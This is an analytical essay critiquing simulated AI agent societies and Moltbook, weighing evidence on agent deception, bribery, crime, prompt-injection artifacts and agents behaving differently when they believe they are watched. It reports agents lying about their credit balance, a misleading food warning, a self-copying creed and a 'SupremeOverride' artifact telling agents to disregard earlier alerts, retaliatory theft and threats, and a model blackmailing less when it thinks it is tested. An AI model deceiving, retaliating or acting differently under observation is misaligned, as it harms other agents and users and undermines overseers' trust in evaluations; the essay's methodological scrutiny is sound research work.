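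Akkil and colleagues call this a "self-organized two-agent research program". They sensibly don't rely on Lovely's findings, which come from a sample of five. The evidence that the programme was joint is also slight, because they report that Lovely cited Kade but not that Kade cited Lovely. Lovely and Kade did work together on at least one text, the letter welcoming Lux, the resident who never arrived.

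Much of the project follows the designers' text. The prompt describes scientific exploration as "the richest calling in Emergence World", and publishing blog posts restores an agent's Influence. The constitution requires grant pitches to link to evidence such as a blog post, so research could also help pay for the energy that keeps an agent alive. Kade's role is to blog every result and bet publicly on predictions. Lovely's role is to document events and preserve the town's history, which also fits another of Lovely's projects, a brick monument to dead residents.

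Lovely's predictions are harder to explain, because betting on outcomes was Kade's job. Lovely may have learned the practice from Kade's posts, which would mean one agent influenced another. Or Claude may tend to present research this way. In the town where Claude ran every resident, Anchor proposed on the first day that all public research claims must be testable, and the rule passed.

Stopping Kade halfway through the run would help show whether Kade and Lovely shared an aim. If Lovely then took over Kade's unfinished work, or recruited another resident to do it, the project would have survived the loss of a member. If Lovely went on publishing as before, it would be simpler to say that one agent had read the other's blog and that the two had similar habits.

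## Deception, influence on other agents and remarks about being watched

An agent that builds on another agent's blog post or artifact may be relying on false information, either because the writer lied or because it made a mistake. Deception here means a false statement that serves a goal and comes from an agent whose record shows it had access to the truth.

Suppose an agent tells a neighbour that the village well is dry. If the well was dry when the agent last looked but has since refilled, the claim is an error. If the agent has never seen the well, it has invented the claim, as language models often do when they lack a detail. If the claim is part of a ghost story, it is fiction. But if the agent's prompt lists the well as full and the agent makes the claim to keep the water for itself, the claim is deception.

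All these agents play characters to some degree, so playing a character can't excuse every falsehood. A story counts as fiction when its audience can tell it is fiction. If a neighbouring agent goes thirsty because it believed a false claim about a well, it has been deceived, even if the speaker's model was playing a villain.

Researchers can save every prompt a language-model agent received, so they can check whether the truth was available to it more easily than they could for a person. Showing that a falsehood served an end is harder, because a random mistake can also benefit the agent. To test this, they could fill the agent's bucket and see whether it still says the well is dry. The definition also leaves out true statements chosen to mislead, so counts based on it will miss some dishonesty.

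### FoodWarning1

*TerraLingua* reports that deception was rare among its agents, but it describes one case. An agent left an artifact named FoodWarning1, in which it wrote that food was reportedly sparse in the south and advised readers to consider other routes. In its logged reasoning, the agent wrote that it had created the artifact "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse", in the hope of having a clear path.

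The agent's goal is explicit in this reasoning, but the rest of the definition is harder to check. The paper's account of the case omits how much food lay to the south and whether the agent could see it. If the agent saw plenty, it lied. If it hadn't looked, it made up a claim it hoped would be useful. If the south really was bare, it told its readers the truth by accident while trying to deceive them. The agent's observations from that turn would help determine which of these happened.

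The logged reasoning is fairly good evidence of intent. Other agents couldn't read it, so it wasn't written to impress or threaten them, and a model trained to be helpful has little reason to call its own warning misleading unless it was planning to mislead as it wrote.

But the sentence is in the past tense, like the notes that agents leave themselves for the next turn, which come last in the reply, after the action and the message. If the sentence comes from such a note, the model had already chosen to create the artifact and could have made up a plausible reason afterwards. Reasoning written before the choice would be stronger evidence. The agent's personality scores also matter because they include one for honesty, and the researchers define its low end as calculating and status-seeking. A low score might have prompted the model to write what a schemer would write.

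Researchers could check whether the agent then went south and ate, which would match its stated plan. They could also rerun the turn 20 times with no other agents in view. If the warning was meant to keep rivals away, it should appear less often in those reruns.

A program called the AI Anthropologist labels TerraLingua's logs. Under its instructions for checking labels, a message is misinformation only if it contradicts observed reality, which is a stricter test than a confession. This reduces false accusations, but it may miss lies about places that the logs don't show, so deception may be less rare than the labels suggest.

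At step 324, an artifact announced food worth 386 energy, although the food in the paper's sample prompt is worth 10. At step 434, an artifact titled SupremeOverride told readers to disregard all previous alerts and called that announcement bad. The paper classifies both texts as routine information. Because the observations are missing, it is unclear whether the announcement was a lure, an invention or an accurate report of unusually rich food.

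### Checking claims against the ledger

Emergence World has better evidence about lies, because many of them concerned money. The town's program recorded payments, thefts and rewards, and each agent's prompt displayed its credit balance. Researchers could therefore check an agent's claim that it had no credits.

Akkil and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 logged actions from the five towns in batches of 50. It flagged 81 as deceptive. They then checked the flagged claims against the credit ledger, the balances that the program reported after thefts and recharges, and the records of votes, proposals and other actions.

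Suppose an agent starts with three credits, receives two from a grant and spends one on recharging, which leaves it with four. If it then tells five neighbours that it has none and needs one to survive, the ledger shows that the claim is false. The classifier may flag each of the five messages separately, even though they all repeat the same false claim.

| World | Flags | False pleas of poverty | Other confirmed deception | Declared experiments | Not deception | Could not be checked |
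| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 32 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 17 |

The audit confirmed 50 of the 81 flags, or 39 if the declared experiments are excluded. Some of the 14 false alarms were accurate complaints. One Gemini agent reported that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the classifier labelled this a fabrication although the town's records supported it. The classifier received only 50 actions at a time, with long entries cut at 300 characters, so it often lacked the records needed to check a claim. The 17 unverifiable flags include boasts such as a claim to have rewritten the ledger, which no tool in the town could do.

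Even some confirmed cases of deception are doubtful under the definition used here. Genome, an agent in the mixed world, tried to send a credit, but the transfer failed for lack of funds. Two seconds later, Genome said it had sent the credit, which the log showed was false. But Genome may have assumed the payment had gone through, and it's unclear what it would gain from a lie the recipient could easily discover.

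In the researchers' example from the Grok world, Mira held about 15 credits while announcing that she was at zero energy, dying and in need of one credit. She repeated this over several messages, which they say rules out an out-of-date balance in her prompt as the explanation. Yet she never recharged. An agent lying to survive would presumably have spent the credits it already had, so this looks at least as much like confusion as fraud.

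In the declared experiments, Claude agents spread false claims to see how the town would react. Anvil, for example, told Spark to promote one in a public blog or billboard post. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether such experiments should count as violations. Under the definition above, they are deception because the agents knew the claims were false and spread them for a purpose. This is still deception for readers who hadn't been told about the experiment, even if the agents planned it in advance.

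### Why the town without crimes had the most false pleas

The Claude world had no punches, thefts or arsons, but it had 18 confirmed false claims of poverty, more than any other world. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a world can be free of crime and still be "the worst at honesty".

The absence of crimes is easier to explain than the ranking. The tools for punching, stealing and arson carry warnings, but agents lie using the same tools as in ordinary conversation, so they see no warning before they do it. A model that reliably avoids tools labelled as crimes may be less careful about what it says. Researchers could test this by giving the messaging tools a warning against false claims about money.

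Claude agents also needed credits but never stole them, so they could get them only through grants, gifts and begging. Agents in their town gave one another an average of 0.81 credits each per day, or about 120 over the whole run. If every false plea had brought in the single credit that such pleas typically requested, the pleas would account for about 15 per cent of that total. They had a chance of working because the town was fairly generous. But the prompt showed each agent a rough credit bracket for every other resident, so a neighbour might have been able to notice the lie.

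The ranking is weak because the Claude and Grok agents made pleas at practically the same rate. All ten Claude agents lived for 15 days and made 18 pleas, or 0.12 per agent per day. The Grok agents were dead within four days and made four pleas, or at least 0.10 per agent per day.

Counting every message separately also inflates the totals. According to Akkil and colleagues, the 29 Claude flags came from about six episodes. Two of those were probably the experiments, which leaves roughly four episodes of false begging. The Gemini world might rank higher if anyone could check its eight unverifiable claims. Its classifier also came from the same model family as its agents, which may have affected what the classifier flagged.

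The mixed world casts further doubt on the idea that dishonesty is a trait of particular models. The researchers think it is, because Gemini agents made 10 of the 12 confirmed deceptive statements there and Claude agents made none. (They also say that all three flags against Grok agents were confirmed, which would bring the total to 13, so one of these figures must be wrong.) But Claude agents had the most confirmed lies in their own town. At that rate, the two Claude agents in the mixed world would have made three or four false pleas. Since lies came in bursts, finding none is unsurprising and is weak evidence about the model.

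The most interesting part of the Claude result is that the classifier flagged nothing in that town on the first nine dates, and all 29 flags came later. A one-week test would have found neither crimes nor lies. With so few episodes, the late start could be chance, but it is a better argument for long runs than the crime totals, which had diverged within the first week.

The audit can't show how many lies the classifier missed, because the researchers checked only what it had flagged. For claims about money, they could instead search for every message in which an agent stated its balance and compare those statements with the ledger. This would give a rate of false statements as well as a count.

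### Bribes that nobody paid

Agents also tried to influence one another with offers. In the Grok world alone, they made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, which Akkil and colleagues define as paying an agent to harm or pressure someone else. Such an offer can be dishonest even if nothing in it is false. The classifier flagged four offers by Claude agents in the mixed world as deception, although the agents had openly offered credits for votes.

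Almost none of these deals went through. The researchers found no completed bribes in any world but listed two bought votes. In the Grok world, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals as promised, but neither paid the other. In the mixed world, an agent received a credit bounty for its vote, returned it and announced that its support was not for sale. The researchers' test for a bought vote requires both a payment and the promised vote, so strictly speaking neither case meets it.

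One reason may be that the town had no way to enforce a deal, so an agent that paid first could lose its credits and one that voted first might never be paid. A single vote was also worth little, because a proposal needed six votes besides the proposer's. Making an offer was also easier than keeping it, which required an agent to remember the deal, have the credits and use the payment tool at the right time.

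The roles probably encouraged the offers. Flora's instructions were to lobby agents before votes, and Anchor's were to use credit leverage. The models followed these instructions in conversation but rarely carried them through. To test whether trust was the obstacle, researchers could add a tool that holds a payment and releases it only after the vote. If deals still failed, the agents probably lacked the ability or the inclination to complete them.

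### A creed that asked to be copied

In the public version of TerraLingua, some artifacts seemed designed to influence their readers. Cognizant describes a creed with an instruction for every agent that encountered it to copy the creed into every artifact the agent made. The creed spread across 587 artifacts, 128 agents and seven family trees. Other texts contained instructions disguised as scripture or system messages.

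Cognizant calls such texts prompt injections, meaning instructions hidden in material that a model is supposed to treat as information. They can work because a language model receives its rules, its neighbours' messages and the artifact at its location as text in the same prompt, and it may not distinguish between their sources.

The creed was not necessarily deceptive, since an open request to copy something makes no false claim. A text disguised as a system message makes a false claim about who wrote it. SupremeOverride, the artifact in the research version that told agents to ignore earlier alerts, was worded like an official command, although its readers may not have taken it for one.

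The figures show that the creed spread widely, with an average of 4.6 artifacts for each of the 128 agents. They don't show how persuasive it was, because Cognizant doesn't report how many agents read it and ignored it. The creed was very effective if only 150 agents read it, but if 5,000 did, most of them resisted it.

Copying the creed may change an agent's behaviour only slightly, since the agent could repeat it in every artifact while foraging, sharing and reproducing exactly as before. As with the haiku, some agents might have copied the creed without being told to. To test this, researchers could plant two versions in separate copies of the world, one with the instruction to copy and one with a harmless sentence of the same length in its place. If both spread equally well, the instruction did not increase copying.

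To find out whether the creed changed anything else, researchers would need to compare its readers with similar agents that never read it. Comparing readers with the rest of the population would be misleading, because agents that visit many artifacts probably differ from those that don't. Placing the creed in randomly chosen artifacts would largely remove this problem.

Cognizant says that whether these attempts succeeded matters less than the fact that agents independently discovered they could influence one another this way. That claim depends on who first wrote the creed. Cognizant's account doesn't identify the first author, who could have been a visitor.

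False information can also spread without deception. Cognizant mentions false coordinates that became tradition because offspring trusted inherited records. In the research version, moving a note can make its coordinates wrong, so agents could pass on false coordinates even if all of them are honest.

### Agents that wrote about being watched

Some agents in TerraLingua described their world as an experiment. One spent its last 42 steps developing a theory that survival was not the real test. It wrote, "We are being observed for how we behave knowing death is certain." It then edited a dead rival's monument to warn later readers that they lived in a cage. Others called the world a psychological observatory or addressed the researchers they believed were watching.

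Reports of similar remarks in Emergence World are less detailed. Antena 3 says that one group apparently began to realise it might be in a simulation, but doesn't identify the group. Akkil and colleagues describe a more specific case, in which Mira used billboards to run tests on the humans watching her.

These agents were right that people were watching, but their prompts and environments made this easy to infer. In the research version of TerraLingua, agents read that they are in a "2D grid world" with hidden mechanics to uncover, and their lives are counted in timesteps. The public world also contained texts planted by people, including the mock scripture. In Emergence World, Mira's prompt states that she is an AI agent and names the model that powers her. She also had access to the internet.

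Remarks about being watched may also come from fiction, where prisoners who discover that their world is a test and last messages left for those who come after are familiar themes. An agent with 42 steps left and a monument to write on could easily write such a message, whether or not it has noticed any real evidence of an audience.

Either explanation could account for the words. The agent's belief may also have changed what it did, which matters more to researchers because agents that behave well for an audience may behave differently without one. Mira's case is the better candidate for this, since she reportedly acted on the idea that humans could read her posts. But her role included social experiments, and the operators may have been just another group of subjects. If she changed her posts in response to signs of how people reacted, that would be stronger evidence that her belief about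 them guided her conduct.

### What would separate the explanations

Research on whether models recognise tests suggests how to investigate this. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92.

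Every agent in TerraLingua or Emergence World is part of an experiment, so an agent that says it is being watched is correct even if it hasn't recognised any sign of observation. To show that an agent recognises observation, researchers would need to vary the clues and see whether its remarks change with them. They could remove words such as "grid world" and "timestep" from the prompt. They could also ask the same model for a story about a dying creature in an ordinary forest. If the creature also begins to suspect unseen observers, the theme probably comes from fiction.

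In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 had the opportunity to blackmail someone in a fictional company. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was being tested. This doesn't prove that the belief that it was being tested caused the restraint, because something else in the model's reasoning could have led to both.

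In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) altered the models' written reasoning to weaken or strengthen their awareness of being evaluated, and found evidence that this awareness reduced covert misbehaviour.

A persistent world would allow a similar experiment. Researchers could save an agent just after it has written about being watched and run two sets of copies, one with the remark still in memory and one with a sentence about the weather in its place. If the copies with the remark stole less or gave more away, the belief that they were watched would have affected their conduct. If both sets behaved alike, the remark probably didn't reflect a belief that influenced how the agent acted.

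## From a simulated world to a claim about AI systems

Even if researchers established why one simulated agent stole less when it believed that people were watching, they would have learned something about that agent in that world. News coverage usually reaches further. Live Science put the question in a headline: would agents that resorted to crime in a simulated town do the same in the real world? Anyone who uses the town as evidence that they would needs four premises:

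- The agents produced the behaviour themselves, without a person writing it or telling them to do it.
- The behaviour happens again when researchers rerun the world.
- It comes from the models or from the mix of agents, not from the way the designers built the town.
- Agents that companies put to work will behave in the same way.

If each premise is 80 per cent likely given the ones above it, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent (0.8⁴). If any premise fails, deployed agents might still misbehave for other reasons, but the town would not be good evidence that they will.

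### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, made the question of authorship urgent. Within three days, more than 150,000 agents had registered. In some posts, agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

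Much of this may have come from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects investigators' findings. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database was unsecured and that about 17,000 human accounts operated its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media reported that anyone could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

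Li tried to separate the two kinds of post by their timing. The software behind Moltbook's agents, OpenClaw, wakes an agent every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can make an agent post at any moment. For each account, Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation, or CoV:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

An account with gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours has a CoV of 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap but a CoV of 1.30. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent human-influenced and 29.9 per cent unclear.

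The autonomous share is probably an underestimate. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time. In the long run its CoV is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts half the times it wakes scores 0.71 and counts as unclear. It would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to count as autonomous. The same formula supports the upper threshold, because random skipping alone can't raise the long-run CoV above 1.

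A break in service can make an agent that posts regularly look human-influenced. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach. An agent with 59 gaps of four hours between posts and one gap of 48 hours would have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 1.19, so it would count as human-influenced unless the calculation left out the shutdown.

Li treats the shutdown as the main check on the method. Agents needed new login credentials afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This is consistent with people being at their keyboards when the site came back. Yet Li gives two incompatible explanations of the restart. One is that agents with regular timing had to wait for their owners to log them in again, and the other is that these agents needed no manual help and resumed before the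 human operators did.

Two other possible signs of human involvement, the wording of posts and the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners, were not significantly related to timing. Li concludes that these signs and timing capture different kinds of influence. That may be right, but then the other two signs can't confirm that the timing measure works.

The study's best-known conclusion is that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Li looked for the first account to post on each of six themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, and found that none was clearly autonomous. However, only four of the six accounts could be classified by timing. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous and they are as likely as other accounts to start a theme, a group of four would include no autonomous account about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴).

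Li also notes that the themes became rarer after the restart, as expected if people had to keep promoting them. But the phrase "my human", which Li traces to the site's instructions to agents, declined almost fourfold, more than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism did. People may also have prompted fewer posts about consciousness, or agents may have moved on to other subjects.

The evidence of manipulation is stronger for comments. Four accounts wrote about 32 per cent of all comments, and posted almost all of theirs on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li attributes this to automated scripts under coordinated control. Counts of active agents or total comments would have made this activity look like a lively society.

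### Regular timing, human instructions

Better timing data would answer only part of the question. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, describes the files in which owners set out an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent that posts a manifesto every four hours while its owner sleeps may be following its file exactly. Another owner may leave the file vague, so that the model supplies most of the content.

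*Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that one Moltbook account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, about once every three and a half minutes. That rate is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show who chose the subject of the posts. The study didn't verify that all accounts were non-human, and it had no comparable set of posts by people. Some of the patterns it found may therefore be common wherever anyone discusses AI news.

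People had the same argument about a single agent. *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) reposted a programmer's account of an agent that published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. The programmer described the agent as acting autonomously. A reader replied that nobody could know this without seeing the prompt.

Akkil and colleagues published the prompt that the agents in Emergence World received, and their program logged every action, so it is very unlikely that an outsider secretly started Flora's fires. The research version of TerraLingua is similarly well documented, but visitors to the public version can write an agent's motives. The possibility that a human was typing is therefore a strong reason to doubt stories from Moltbook, but a much weaker reason to doubt results from the closed worlds. The harder question there is how far the designers' own prompt suggested the behaviour.

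### What could another run change?

Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs of each town were broadly alike, but they did not publish the number of runs or the range of results. This may not matter much for the largest contrasts. If the runs were broadly alike, chance is a poor explanation for the difference between zero crimes in the Claude town and 683 in the Gemini town.

Smaller differences are harder to establish. The five towns produced 70,489 logged actions, but the actions within a town depend on one another. Without Blackbox's first punch in the Grok town, for example, the day might have gone differently for several agents. The sample size for measuring how much a town's outcome varies is therefore the number of runs.

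Suppose five runs of the Grok town had produced 95, 120, 183, 210 and 260 crimes. Only the 183 is a real result, and the other four are invented for illustration. The mean would be 173.6, with a standard error of about 30 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 90 to 257. These results would easily distinguish the Grok town from a Claude town that never had a crime, but not from a mixed town with an average of 237.

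A count of zero also needs a confidence interval. If the Claude town had no crimes in any of five runs, the true chance of at least one crime in a run could still be as high as 45 per cent, because a town with that chance would produce five crime-free runs about 5 per cent of the time. Ten crime-free runs would lower the limit to 26 per cent, and 59 would bring it below 5 per cent.

Repeated runs matter most for the memorable episodes. The researchers say that the "qualitative macro-behavior" was consistent, which covers outcomes like survival and disorder but not necessarily whether Mira voted for her own removal in every run. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that the company called her vote the "first recorded instance of an AI agent choosing to self-terminate". One vote can support that claim but can't show a tendency. Restarting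 the mixed town 20 times from the day before the vote would give some idea of how likely that vote was.

On the project's web page, Akkil and colleagues also draw general lessons that five towns can hardly support. They write that coordination in agent societies either emerges fully or collapses into total dysfunction. Yet three agents survived in the mixed town, which continued to pass laws, and the same page describes the town's outcomes as intermediate.

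They also propose a trade-off between creativity and stability, because the Gemini town had both the most conceptually rich conversation and the most violence. Even if the two qualities were unrelated, the same town would rank first in both by chance one time in five. TerraLingua's five runs per version are a better basis for general claims, although a single unusually long run could explain some of the differences there too.

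### The same models in different company

Every town had the same prompt, so the differences between them must come mainly from the models, from chance, or from the way agents affected one another. But a violation rate also depends on the prompt, tools and memory the model was given, so the Grok figure describes Grok only in this setup.

Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct also depends on the agents around it. They call a shift towards those agents' norms "normative drift", and they conclude that safety is a property of an "ecosystem" as well as of a model. As evidence, they compare each model's agents in a town of their own with the same model's agents in the mixed town. The rates below are the percentage of actions that were violations.

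| Model | Its agents in the mixed town | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Anchor, Flora, Mira | 5.3 | 4.2 | 219 |
| Grok | Anvil, Blackbox, Genome | 4.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | Horizon, Spark | 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Claude | Kade, Lovely | 0 | 0.04 | 3 |

Grok changed by far the most. The researchers suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained its agents. But the two towns also differ in which characters Grok ran. It ran all ten in its own town and only three in the mixed town. Anchor and Flora, who were heavily involved in the fighting in the Grok town, ran on Gemini in the mixed one.

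Comparing Anvil, Blackbox and Genome with the same three characters in the Grok town would remove this problem. Roles probably don't explain the whole fall, since Kade, whose role has nothing to do with fighting, had a rate of 3.6 per cent in the Grok town. But Blackbox committed nine of the Grok agents' ten violations in the mixed town and the other two agents committed one between them, so the new rate mostly reflects one agent's occasional violations.

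If the surrounding agents did make the difference, they could have done so through retaliation, without changing anyone's norms. Suppose every attack has a 90 per cent chance of provoking another. One initial attack then leads to a chain of ten attacks on average, including the first. If the chance is 20 per cent, the average chain is only 1.25 attacks long. Grok agents may have had fewer neighbours who hit back in the mixed town than when they lived only with other Grok agents. Their violation rate would then have dropped even if their idea of acceptable behaviour had stayed the same.

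Grok's results don't fit a simple pull towards the neighbours' behaviour well either. Judging from the published rates, about 1.6 per cent of the other seven agents' actions were violations, and Grok's rate fell from well above that to well below it. Akkil and colleagues describe the population as a "low-violation majority" when they explain why Grok improved, but as a "high-violation majority" when they discuss the Claude agents. Both descriptions have some basis, because most residents rarely offended while two offended often. But if researchers can choose either description after seeing the result, normative drift can explain both a rise and a fall.

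### Two arsonists and one retaliation

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 violations, so the average for Gemini's three agents depends heavily on which agents are counted. Without Mira, whose rate was less than half of Flora's, the combined rate would rise to about 6 per cent, higher than Gemini's 5.3 per cent in its own town. The apparent decline from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent therefore depends too much on one agent to count as evidence that the other models restrained Gemini.

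The claim about Claude has attracted the most attention because it suggests that a safe model can start to misbehave around agents that misbehave. It relies on three of 8,168 acts, all by Kade in one episode on day 10. After Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened her once and stole from her twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations.

Without the threat, which falls outside the researchers' definition of a crime, Claude's rate would be 0.02 per cent. More importantly, Kade, running on the same model in both towns, took only 1,826 actions in the Claude town, compared with 4,122 in the mixed town. If Kade averaged one such episode every 4,122 actions in either town, there would be about a 64 per cent chance of seeing none in the Claude town. The figures are therefore consistent with Kade being equally prone to such episodes in both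 towns.

Kade mentioned Flora's fires in the threat, which suggests that they led to the thefts. But that is retaliation against one agent, and it isn't clear that Kade had adopted a norm. If Kade had learned from its neighbours that theft was acceptable, it would presumably have stolen from others besides Flora. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we don't know how Kade would have responded there.

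Emergence World could be used to find out, because it can simulate a rogue agent. Researchers could put a scripted arsonist in the Claude town and have it burn Kade's home twice. If Kade responded with threats and theft, provocation would be enough to produce that behaviour without a population of offenders. In another version, Kade's neighbours would rob one another but never Kade. If Kade then began robbing people, normative drift would be a much better explanation than provocation.

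Akkil and colleagues also base their case on the mixed town's crime curve, which rose quickly and then levelled off. In the paper they suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint, and they call the curve's shape the "empirical anchor" for normative drift. On their web page they give a simpler explanation, that the curve levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. To look for restraint, they would need to plot violations per action among the survivors.

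The mixed town is reasonable but preliminary evidence that an agent's behaviour depends on the agents around it. Kade had an arsonist to retaliate against, and Grok's agents may have had fewer opponents who fought back. That is a good reason to test agents in groups. Testing the stronger claim, that agents absorb one another's norms, would take several runs in which the roles stay fixed and only the neighbours' models change.

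### Would deployed agents do the same?

In comments quoted by Verdict, Satya Nitta, Emergence's chief executive and a co-author of the study, applies the results to financial networks, telecoms, robots, drones and vehicles. As in such deployments, errors in Emergence World have time to accumulate and agents can run alongside other companies' models, which a short test of a single agent doesn't allow. Emergence World also provides live news and internet access.

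This makes the town more realistic than an exam in some respects, but its results apply to a real deployment only if that deployment shares whatever caused the behaviour. By Verdict's figures, 507 of the Gemini town's 683 crimes were physical conflicts, and an agent that orders parts for a factory can't physically attack anyone. Such an agent also usually has a task and a user, while the town had no overall goal and its residents had to earn the energy that kept them alive. The town's penalties were fictional, and a model might respond differently to the risk of angering a fictional neighbour than to the risk of losing a customer's money.

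The game-like framing could make agents behave either worse or better than they would in a real setting. Emergence World tells agents when arson would suit their "character", which may encourage a model to play a villain. But in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, GPT-4o attacked less often when it was told it was in a game, and in Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it stated that the situation wasn't real.

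The choice of models also limits the comparison. Akkil and colleagues used "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" versions for most of the towns because long runs with ten agents are expensive, and they warn that flagship models may behave differently. A stronger model might keep itself alive more reliably than GPT-5-mini did, but it might also be better at committing fraud. However, companies that run many agents all day have the same reason to choose cheaper models, so these results may be more relevant to some deployments than results from the best models.

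Realism also has a drawback, because live news and internet access let events outside the researchers' control influence the agents. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to attribute behaviour to a single cause, and say they can switch the live data off. A sensible approach would be to find the cause with the live data off, then check whether the effect persists with it on.

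### How the simulation became a warning

Others have been less cautious in treating the simulated crimes as a warning about real systems. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026) is an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to its AI-generated summary, the experiment raises concerns about using autonomous AI in the real world. Listing the experiment as a possible hazard is defensible, but a count of the monitor's entries would include these fires even though they damaged no real buildings.

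In *Fortune*, Angelo connected the study to a Deloitte survey in which only 21 per cent of companies reported mature governance for the risks of AI agents. The survey suggests that many companies would be badly prepared if their agents misbehaved, but it provides no evidence about whether agents will behave as they did in the town.

Nitta makes the strongest claim, telling Verdict that "no amount of model-level guardrails" will stop such systems from becoming unpredictable over time. The study didn't test that claim, and the Claude town went 15 days without a recorded crime. Nitta recommends formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system stays within specified limits. His company builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how companies make them safe.

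There is a good argument for part of his proposal that doesn't depend on the town resembling the real world. If a program blocks an action, the agent can't perform it, whatever its model writes. Blocking the arson tool would have prevented every fire that Flora and Mira set with it, but not the false pleas of poverty, which agents sent through ordinary messages. Companies would need other safeguards against harm that agents can do through messages alone.

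Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety group Apollo Research, told Scientific American that unauthorised behaviour by agents from several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training, though he said the science is too immature to show whether it is inevitable. Some of the evidence comes from outside simulated societies. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission during an OpenAI evaluation, and PBS reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents acted together in an attack. Such cases make it more plausible that groups of deployed agents will do things nobody intended, but they don't show whether a particular company's agents would respond to provocation as Kade did.

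A company could test that directly. Two agents would book loading bays at a shared warehouse for different firms. One would repeatedly cancel the other's bookings, and the booking system would let the second agent retaliate. The second agent's prompt would contain no characters, energy levels or advice about dominance, and it could report the problem to a person. Researchers could run the test many times in a copy of the real booking system, with and without the cancellations. If the second agent began cancelling its rival's bookings only after losing its own, Kade's response would have carried over to ordinary work. If it reported the problem and kept working, the town would have been a poor guide to behaviour in this job.
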